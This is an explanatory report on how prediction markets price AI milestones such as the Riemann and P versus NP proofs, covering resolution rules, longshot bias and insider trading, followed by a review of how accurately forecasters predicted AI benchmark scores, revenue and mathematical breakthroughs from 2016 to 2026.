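The midpoint can be misleading when few people trade. For 23 November, Yes cost 62 cents and No cost 65, so the best offer to buy Yes was 35 cents. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 49%, although nobody had offered to buy or sell at that price.

An event is at least as likely to happen by a later deadline as by an earlier one, because anything that happens by Monday has also happened by Tuesday. The midpoints between the buying and selling prices for Anthropic listing by 23, 24 and 25 November fit this rule, at 49%, 49% and 57%. The prices to buy Yes were 62, 60 and 61 cents, so the earliest deadline had the highest price. That did not create a risk-free profit, because buying Yes for the 24th and No for the 23rd would have cost $1.25 and paid $1 unless Anthropic listed on exactly the 24th.

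Manifold, where people bet with play money called mana, instead uses an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, so traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side of a bet. In its simplest form, a pool holds Yes shares and No shares, and the product of the two numbers must stay constant. If the pool holds 100 of each, the price is 50%. A trader who spends 50 mana on Yes adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, then takes out Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. The trader now has 83 Yes shares, the pool has 150 No and 67 Yes, and the price is 69%. If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same bet would have moved the price to only 52%.

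The exchanges also differ in who decides the outcome. Polymarket relies on an outside service called UMA. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the contract pays out if nobody objects within a set time. If somebody objects, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote, and traders can't collect their money until the vote is over. In May 2026, Orrery's *Resolution Watch* listed four contracts that had passed their end dates without closing cleanly.

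Kalshi settles its own contracts, using a source named in the rules. In a CFTC filing for a contract on student debt, Kalshi itself also determined that the contract met its vetting framework, which the CFTC had reviewed earlier. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually decides how it resolves. Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* requires AI to supply a key part of the proof, a criterion that its creator admits is "a little fuzzy and subjective".

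### What people bet on

AI questions account for a tiny part of trading on prediction markets. Asterisk counted dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket up to March 2026, with $25 million traded on which company would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi alone traded about $142 billion of contracts in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of it in parlays, which combine several bets into one (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*).

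| Type of contract | Example | Trading | Bearing on AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on a date | Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" | $25 million for the whole group | Shows who leads, not how good the models are |
| Release date | GPT-5, Sora, OpenAI's browser | Over $309,000 from 13 accounts on the browser | Mostly a company's schedule |
| Company event | Anthropic's listing date | $6.5 million | Very little |
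| Test score | MNX's futures | Small | Direct |
| Mathematical proof | P versus NP; any of 129 open conjectures | 24 traders on the conjectures | Direct, if the wording fits |

The best-model contracts only rank companies and don't measure progress. If every company's models became twice as good overnight, the ranking and the odds could stay the same. Kalshi settles its weekly contract using Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer, so a company could win by making its model's answers more pleasant to read. Traders who know this will bet on what Arena's voters like. Asterisk reports that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure.

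### Locked-up money and overpriced longshots

A Yes contract with a 90% chance of paying $1 in three years is worth about 80 cents to someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere (0.9 / 1.04³). The matching No contract, with a 10% chance of paying $1, is worth 8.9 cents. Together they are worth only 89 cents, but the exchange needs a full dollar to back each pair. A well-informed trader would therefore buy Yes only below 80 cents and buy No only when Yes is above 91 cents, and would have no reason to correct a price between those two.

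For unlikely events, this band lies almost entirely above the true probability. If the chance is 2%, the price of Yes can rise to nearly 13 cents before selling it earns more than a bank deposit. An extreme example is Kalshi's contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before he dies or August 2099, whichever comes first. In April 2026, the last Yes trade was at 11 cents and No cost 90 cents, according to a dataset of Kalshi contracts on Hugging Face. Someone certain that Musk would never go could make 10 cents by buying No for 90 cents, but the same money in a deposit at 4% interest would earn as much in 2.7 years. Exchanges can reduce this distortion by paying interest on open positions.

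Unlikely outcomes tend to be overpriced even over shorter periods. Some people enjoy a small chance of a large win, and the trader on the other side has to risk a lot to earn little. If a contract costs 3 cents but is worth 1 cent, the seller puts up 97 cents for an expected gain of 2 cents. A price of 3% for a spectacular AI event within a year is therefore weak evidence that its probability is 3% rather than 1%.

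Thin trading makes small probabilities even less reliable. In early November, buying a contract on each of Polymarket's seven ranges for Anthropic's value cost about $1.11, although at most one could pay $1. The displayed odds looked sensible because they were midpoints between the buying and selling prices, and they added up to 99%. But a bet on the range from $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion cost 11 cents for a displayed chance of 7%. Prices can also be too low. Asterisk found that a Kalshi contract on German COVID cases that eventually paid out had traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived.

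More trading improves accuracy only in some cases. Asterisk found that higher volume correlated with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship in shorter ones. One possible reason is that a large volume may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a comparison of platforms during the 2024 American election in which the platform with the most trading and publicity was the least accurate.

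### A proof that may not count

A contract's wording can depart far from the event people care about, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kalshi offered contracts on when the Clay Mathematics Institute would next award a million-dollar Millennium Prize, for which the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP both qualify. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gives the rules and prices from around mid-2026: 3% before 2027, 13% before 2028, 33% before 2029, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035.

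Anyone who bought the first of these at 3 cents expected a breakthrough that almost nobody else did. It came in November, but they will probably still lose their money. Kalshi's rules require the institute to announce the award officially, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. A computer's check of every step isn't enough. The 3% price therefore depended on how quickly people expected a committee to act, as well as on what they expected AI to do. Kalshi also generally doesn't count counterexamples, so a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have answered a 167-year-old question without settling the contract.

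Two Manifold questions about the Riemann hypothesis are at opposite extremes in the evidence they require. *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires publication in a prestigious journal, which can take years. The other, on whether OpenAI would find the first proof, requires only a public document that claims a proof, provided nobody has released a valid one before. The same proof could settle the second question in a day but still be awaiting publication at the first question's deadline, so their prices should differ even if all the traders agree about AI.

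### Insiders at AI companies

People who set release dates can easily win bets on them. Wired revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee who used confidential information to trade on prediction markets. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Wired also reported 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report. Just before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts staked more than $309,000 on the right outcome, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* mentions similar bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. A well-timed bet from a new account is suspicious but doesn't prove that the trader had inside information.

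In May 2026, prosecutors charged Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo with fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Fortune (2026) reported that the bets were on search trends, so they had no bearing on AI progress. Spagnuolo lives in Switzerland, and Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as a sign that American authorities will pursue insider trading on prediction markets anywhere in the world. Exchanges also impose their own, milder penalties. Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years over about $4,000 of trades (Fortune, 2026).

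Insiders probably make prices more accurate, which is why Polymarket and Kalshi have courted them, as Gizmodo notes. But the improvement usually comes only shortly before the event. Someone who learns on Monday that a model will come out on Wednesday can correct Tuesday's price, which is little use to anyone who wanted a forecast six months ahead.

That accuracy comes at other traders' expense. Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026) accepts that insider trading likely improves predictions but notes that other bettors may feel cheated. Traders can also protect themselves by selling at higher prices and buying at lower ones, which makes the market worse. If a contract is worth 50 cents and one buyer in ten already knows that the event will happen, a seller has to charge 55 cents to break even (0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $0.50). Likewise, if one seller in ten knows that it won't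 happen, a buyer can pay only 45 cents. The gap between buying and selling prices grows to 10 cents, and some people stop trading.

Bets can also reveal secrets. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 longshot bets on Polymarket and classed 556 of 12,355 accounts as potential insiders. The main risk it describes is that foreign armies could watch such accounts for signs of an attack. An AI company could also watch them for signs of a rival's launch date.

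### The P versus NP contract

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Kalshi lets people bet on when somebody will resolve it. The price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof, according to a post by the writer Patrick McKenzie that Mowshowitz quotes. On 25 November, the price for a resolution before 2027, 37 days away, was 16%.

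These two prices satisfy the deadline rule, but they are hard to reconcile. If the chance of a solution were the same every day, a 50% chance by the end of 2027 would mean about a 6% chance for the rest of 2026. Prices of 16% and 50% imply a 40% chance in 2027 if nobody solved the problem in 2026 (1 − 0.50/0.84). The daily chance in the last weeks of 2026 would then be more than three times as high as in 2027. That makes sense only if traders suspected that somebody already had a proof. Mowshowitz thought 16% was too high.

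He also thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 made no sense and were too low. If any of them was below the 2028 price, it would break the deadline rule. For example, if Yes for 2030 cost 45 cents and No for 2028 cost 50 cents, a trader could buy both for 95 cents. At least one would pay $1 by early 2028, and both would pay if the solution came in 2028 or 2029. The money would be tied up for only 13 months, so lost interest couldn't explain a much larger violation, though a wide gap between buying and selling prices could.

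Prices can also be consistent with the rule and still be implausible. If the yearly chance fell from 40% in 2027 to 20% in each later year, the price should be 60% for 2029, 68% for 2030 and about 90% for 2035. A price of 60% for 2035 would mean a yearly chance of only 3% after 2027. Some decline is reasonable, because if AI systems failed throughout 2027, people would learn that the problem is very hard. But a fall from 40% to 3% is hard to explain.

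Expectations were much lower before the Riemann proof. In spring 2026, Manifold's traders gave AI a 45% chance of resolving the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, or about 2.5% a year. A commenter on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* calculated an even lower rate from history. The Millennium problems had been open for a combined 500 years and mathematicians had solved one, which is 0.2% per problem per year. Another user replied that this ignored the growth of mathematical knowledge and AI.

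The jump from 5% to 50% isn't absurd, though. It moves the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, so the news has to be 19 times as likely if somebody resolves P versus NP by the end of 2027 as if nobody does. If AI were improving fast enough to resolve it by then, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026 might have had a 50% chance. To justify the jump, the same proof would need a chance of about 2.6% if nobody resolves P versus NP in time, which is quite believable given that forecasters had expected the proof around 2035.

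The timing of the jump is harder to defend. In October, first OpenAI and then Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the belief that P does not equal NP. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Ryan Williams as saying that computer scientists should now put "a little more weight on the plausibility of P = NP". These announcements were much more relevant to whether P equals NP than number theory was, yet the price was still 5% a month later. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and betting markets, didn't know the contract existed until he saw McKenzie's post. The price was probably still 5% partly because few traders were paying attention to the contract, and the Riemann news probably brought in new ones. Mowshowitz considered the jump an overreaction but said the old price had also been too low.

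Buyers seeking insurance could have raised the new price slightly. A fast method for solving these problems would threaten the encryption behind banking and cryptocurrencies, and one user quoted by Raw Story wrote that bitcoin would be worth nothing if P = NP. Someone with a lot of bitcoin might therefore pay more than 50 cents for a contract with a 50% chance of paying out. But the contract would be poor insurance, because most researchers expect that P ≠ NP, which would not break encryption.

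Prices from the first days after a shock may not last either. Nechepurenko compares two jumps in the price of Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory in 2024. The price rose 11 cents after Trump's debate with President Biden, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it had started. It rose by the same amount after the attempt to assassinate Trump, and that gain lasted.

### How well calibrated prediction markets are

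Prediction markets have a good record in politics. Nechepurenko cites a long-run study of the Iowa Electronic Markets in which prices more than 100 days before an election were closer to the result than polls in 451 of 596 comparisons.

The broadest recent evidence comes from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) examined Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets at three stages. It also calculated a skill score, 1 − Brier score / [*b*(1 − *b*)], where *b* is the share of questions that resolved Yes. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always forecasts *b* scores 0.

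| Stage | Average overestimate, all topics | Skill, AI | Skill, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days after opening | 8 points | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Halfway | 6 points | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 3 days before resolution | 1 point | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Prices in new markets with about a year to run predicted outcomes essentially no better than the share of such questions that end in Yes. That is discouraging for anyone who wants early warning of AI progress, although the comparison is slightly unfair because traders can't know that share in advance.

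The overestimates may also reflect Manifold's users more than markets in general. More than 6,000 of the markets were about New Year's resolutions for 2024. Only 16% of these ended in Yes, and their early prices were much less accurate than a forecast of 16% for every market would have been. A commenter also pointed out that the study left out markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, though nobody could have known which markets those would be when the early prices were quoted. The author agreed that this was a flaw and found it surprisingly hard to fix.

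AI questions differ from most of this evidence. Elections recur on a schedule, and last decade's are a fair guide to the next decade's, but the rate at which AI systems solve famous problems has changed within months. A price in line with past frequencies can therefore be far too low. Many AI questions also have distant deadlines. A market on whether something will happen by 2050 can normally have resolved by now only if the answer was Yes, so a sample of resolved markets leaves out the questions that are still open. And because AI questions are seldom independent of each other, the 4,215 AI markets in the study provide much less evidence than the same number of independent markets would.

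### What AI traders do to prices

AI systems now trade too, and Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, argues that this could make prices less informative about new facts, even though better systems should make better forecasts. For example, one investor might visit a supplier and discover unexpectedly strong orders, while another uses AI to find a pattern in published reports. Both move the price, but only the first adds information that wasn't already public. As AI gets better at estimating sales from the reports, the first investor's discovery changes forecasts less, so investors trade less on it and less of that information reaches the price.

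In Shimao's model, the precision with which prices convey private information falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrives, and to 2.07 once investors have retrained their systems on the new prices. But prices become more useful to people with weak tools, because they contain analysis those people couldn't do themselves. As AI spread in simulated markets with trained neural networks, seeing the price improved a limited observer's forecasts by 12.4% more and an advanced observer's by 6.8% less.

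Evidence from outside the simulations is modest but consistent with their results. Shimao gave two language models the same financial data on 50 company quarters, along with a hypothetical private estimate of earnings. The newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than GPT-5.2 did. None of this evidence comes from event contracts, whose traders may behave differently.

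The result matters for AI milestones because the facts that decide them are often private, such as a proof that a company has found but not announced. A forecaster who doesn't know such a fact can be confidently wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, when asked how likely a Riemann proof was within a 40-day window, answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering that somebody might be asking because a proof already existed.

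## How accurate forecasts of AI milestones have been

Since 2021, most people who forecast AI milestones (dated, checkable events such as a benchmark score or a proved theorem) have expected them later than they came. Claude's 0.05% forecast for a Riemann proof was an extreme case of this mistake. But some famous predictions expected milestones far too early, and one group of 421 forecasters came close on most of the benchmark scores they predicted for 2025.

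### The record up to 2024

In 2016, 352 AI experts estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that they predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The only outcome outside their 90% ranges was that AI still hadn't beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. Well-calibrated forecasters would also be expected to have about one outcome in twelve fall outside their 90% ranges.

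Language models then began to improve faster than forecasters expected. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind about scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Steinhardt later reported that the forecasters had expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, and that AI reached 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's contest for 2023, and AI experts had expected even less progress than the forecasters did.

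The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across that question and three about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

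The four outcomes were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters' if the questions are treated as independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved.

The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. On the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

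Metaculus reviewed its own record on AI in 2023. On 64 yes-or-no questions, its users' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better). A critic had described the record as near chance, based on a score of 0.237 for some of the questions. Metaculus replied that 0.207 is well below the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, and that a high score may only mean the questions were hard.

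Metaculus's users clearly did better than they would have by answering 50% on every question, but that is an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the questions had ended in Yes, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The sample is too small to show whether the forecasts were well calibrated. In Metaculus's simulations, perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

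Metaculus's users did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these by, in effect, averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold, such as "before 2026?" and "before 2027?". The users scored 0.096, while treating every answer as equally likely would have scored 0.172. These scores don't measure whether users expected progress to be faster or slower than it was.

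### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people around the end of 2024. They were more bullish about AI progress than most people, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The research group Epoch AI helped to analyse the results, and its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

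The forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, where the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts at machine-learning research tasks, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low on the computer-use test OSWorld (60% forecast, 72.6% actual).

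The forecasters' largest benchmark miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. Forecasting a published score also requires predicting what companies will publish, and some forecasters had thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

Some of the accuracy was easier to achieve than it looks. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, so late respondents had much less progress left to predict.

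Revenue surprised the forecasters more than any benchmark did. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, since revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

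Other bullish forecasters made similar errors. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she expected somewhat faster progress on benchmarks than occurred and much slower revenue growth. On Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a crowd of 15 people forecast 65.7% for FrontierMath, far above the result, and a crowd of eight forecast only $16.3 billion for revenue. These groups are too small for either forecast to be much evidence about Metaculus as a whole.

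### Benjamin Todd's comparison

The broadest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI. It compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by late October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. Todd mostly compared typical forecasts with outcomes, and checked whether the outcomes fell inside his own stated ranges. He didn't calculate an average score for each group.

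By this comparison, superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. Experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, but two of his five formal ones were still much too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI passed that score within months and reached 94% by September 2026. For the same end-of-2026 date, he predicted 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most bullish quarter of superforecasters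 expected 60% or more on that test's hard problems by 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Correcting the second mistake helps, but it doesn't produce a single answer. One way is to assume that the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor each year. FrontierMath scores rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, which roughly doubled the odds, and another year at that rate would give 60%. The same method gives 96% if it starts from the 2% that AI scored only weeks earlier, just before o3.

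Revenue forecasts were again too low. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion a year in July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other open problems

Few people expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems so quickly. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

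A 60% chance by 2040 implies a chance of about 6% in 2026 if the yearly chance was constant. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year at only 5%. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who expected faster progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

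The Riemann hypothesis was settled in November. The Metaculus forecast for when this would happen was in the 2040s in July and still around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz considers it slightly unfair to treat these as live predictions because many users don't update their forecasts.

Old forecasts can pull a median away from what forecasters currently expect. Suppose six of ten people forecast a date in spring and haven't updated since, with answers of 2036, 2040, 2042, 2045, 2050 and 2060. The other four updated last week and now say 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2032. The median of all ten is 2038, while the median of the four current forecasts is 2029. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Forecasters' real expectation in November was therefore probably earlier than 2035, though Mowshowitz doubts that it was anywhere near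 2026.

Even without correcting for stale forecasts, the Metaculus median of 2035 implies about a 7% chance of a proof each year, assuming the yearly chance is constant, or 0.8% for a 40-day window. Claude's estimate for such a window was 0.05%, about 17 times lower, so Claude would have done better by using the Metaculus forecast.

This miss is hard to dismiss as hindsight because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out after the proof, people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of very powerful AI. Had they chosen a theorem afterward, they could always have found one that AI proved earlier than expected.

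### Forecasts that were too fast

Some of the best-known predictions about AI failed in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four:

- In 2016, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.
- Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by the end of 2025.
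- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by then.
- OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site is anonymous and picks the most attention-grabbing claims. It had settled only five by August 2026, so we can't tell from its record how often company leaders are wrong. The only one of the five that proved right was Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025.

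The most detailed forecast to predict faster progress than has occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. If a score was supposed to rise by a certain amount in six months and took eight, the pace was 75%. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised their estimate to about 75% in July. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%.

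The scenario's revenue forecast was nevertheless too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

People who expect very fast progress can still forecast well. In the 2025 survey, three members of the group behind *AI 2027* came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated how well AI would perform. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same overall as those who expected it later.

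The State of AI Report, a yearly review, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025. Its own graders count 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

| Question | Who forecast | When | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms radiologists within five years | Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Yes | Radiologist numbers kept rising | Too fast |
| MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
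| AI olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | Yes | Too slow |
| AI olympiad gold by 2025 | Experts | 2022 | 8.6% | Yes | Too slow |
| 64 yes-or-no AI questions | Metaculus users | Up to 2023 | Various | Brier score 0.207 | Direction unknown |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones | AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 | Too slow |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | Around end of 2024 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
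| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | Around end of 2024 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | Around end of 2024 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | Around end of 2024 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Pace of progress | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 100% | About 75% by July 2026 | Too fast |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Benjamin Todd | August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
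| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Benjamin Todd | August 2025 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | Too slow |
| AI helps solve a Millennium problem | Expert panel | 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 2026 | Too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | 2025–26 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | Metaculus users | July 2026 | 2040s | November 2026 | Too slow |
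| Riemann hypothesis proved | Metaculus users | November 2026 | About 2035 | November 2026 | Too slow |

### Why slow forecasts are easier to catch

Most forecasts in the table were too slow, though not all, and this is partly because of when people check them. A forecast that revenue will be $90 billion at the end of December can prove too low in July, but a forecast of $225 billion can't prove too high until the year is over. Anyone who scores open forecasts in October will therefore find forecasts that were too slow before those that were too fast. This timing can't explain a gap as large as 32% against 94%, but it makes the overall record look more one-sided.

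The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains another early result of this sort. In April and May 2026, experts forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The forecast was almost certainly too low, but early results can only reveal forecasts that were too low, because one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the end of the year.

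The choice of questions also affects whether forecasts turn out too low or too high. People design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, so scores start near zero, where there is far more room for a surprise upwards than downwards. Near the top of the scale, the reverse is true. The best SWE-bench Verified score was already 71.7% after o3, and forecasters who expected it to approach 90% overestimated progress.

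Cotra points out that milestones also tend to be easy to specify, and AI is disproportionately good at tasks of that kind. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives Cotra's own example, ten predictions that Cotra made in January 2026 and scored in August. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones.

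By mid-August, AI had beaten Pokémon, solved the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad and probably become able to make a simple visual novel. All three were among the easier tasks. AI had also proved results worthy of a top mathematics journal, though perhaps not written a publishable paper about them. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which requires months of dealing with venues and caterers. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The probabilities may still turn out to be fairly well calibrated, which would mean that AI completes about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year.

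Many of the forecasts that were too slow also share a cause. MATH scores appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, and FrontierMath appears in several of the later records. Most of the errors could come from underestimating how well language models learned mathematics in 2022 and how much they improved once companies trained them to reason at length from late 2024. A forecaster who foresaw both would have avoided most of the misses, but so would one who was simply optimistic about AI progress. The record is therefore weaker evidence about who will forecast well in 2027 than the number of rows suggests.

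### Long-range forecasts

Forecasts of human-level AI, the ones many people care about most, remain unscored. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. The median superforecaster said 2047. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039.

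The forecasts of benchmark progress that proved too slow are a reason to expect AI milestones earlier than predicted, but they don't show how much earlier. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction. A forecaster can also expect rapid gains on tests but think that test results are weak evidence of how well AI can do ordinary work.

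The wording of a question can change long-range forecasts by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. According to a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025), the slowest of the three scenarios the panel could choose from for 2030 already came close to human-level AI, so anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option.

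The dates in these surveys also keep moving closer. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date given a year before. Revising a forecast after surprising news is sensible, but a forecaster who expects to move the date closer again next year should move it now. Repeated revisions in one direction therefore suggest that the earlier forecasts left something out.

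### Test scores and the economy

Better test scores have not yet brought large economic changes. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Hinton's prediction about radiologists shows how far test scores and economic effects can diverge. The AI Forecast Ledger counts it as wrong because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But Hinton's claim was partly about how well AI would read scans, and hospitals can hire more radiologists even if software reads some scans better than they do.

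*AI 2027* was furthest off on a practical effect, how much AI would speed up AI research. Its creators put the speed-up at just 17% of what they had predicted by that point, according to Second Thoughts, which notes that their overall figure of 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One reason for such gaps, according to Epoch AI, is that tasks on the RE-Bench benchmark have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

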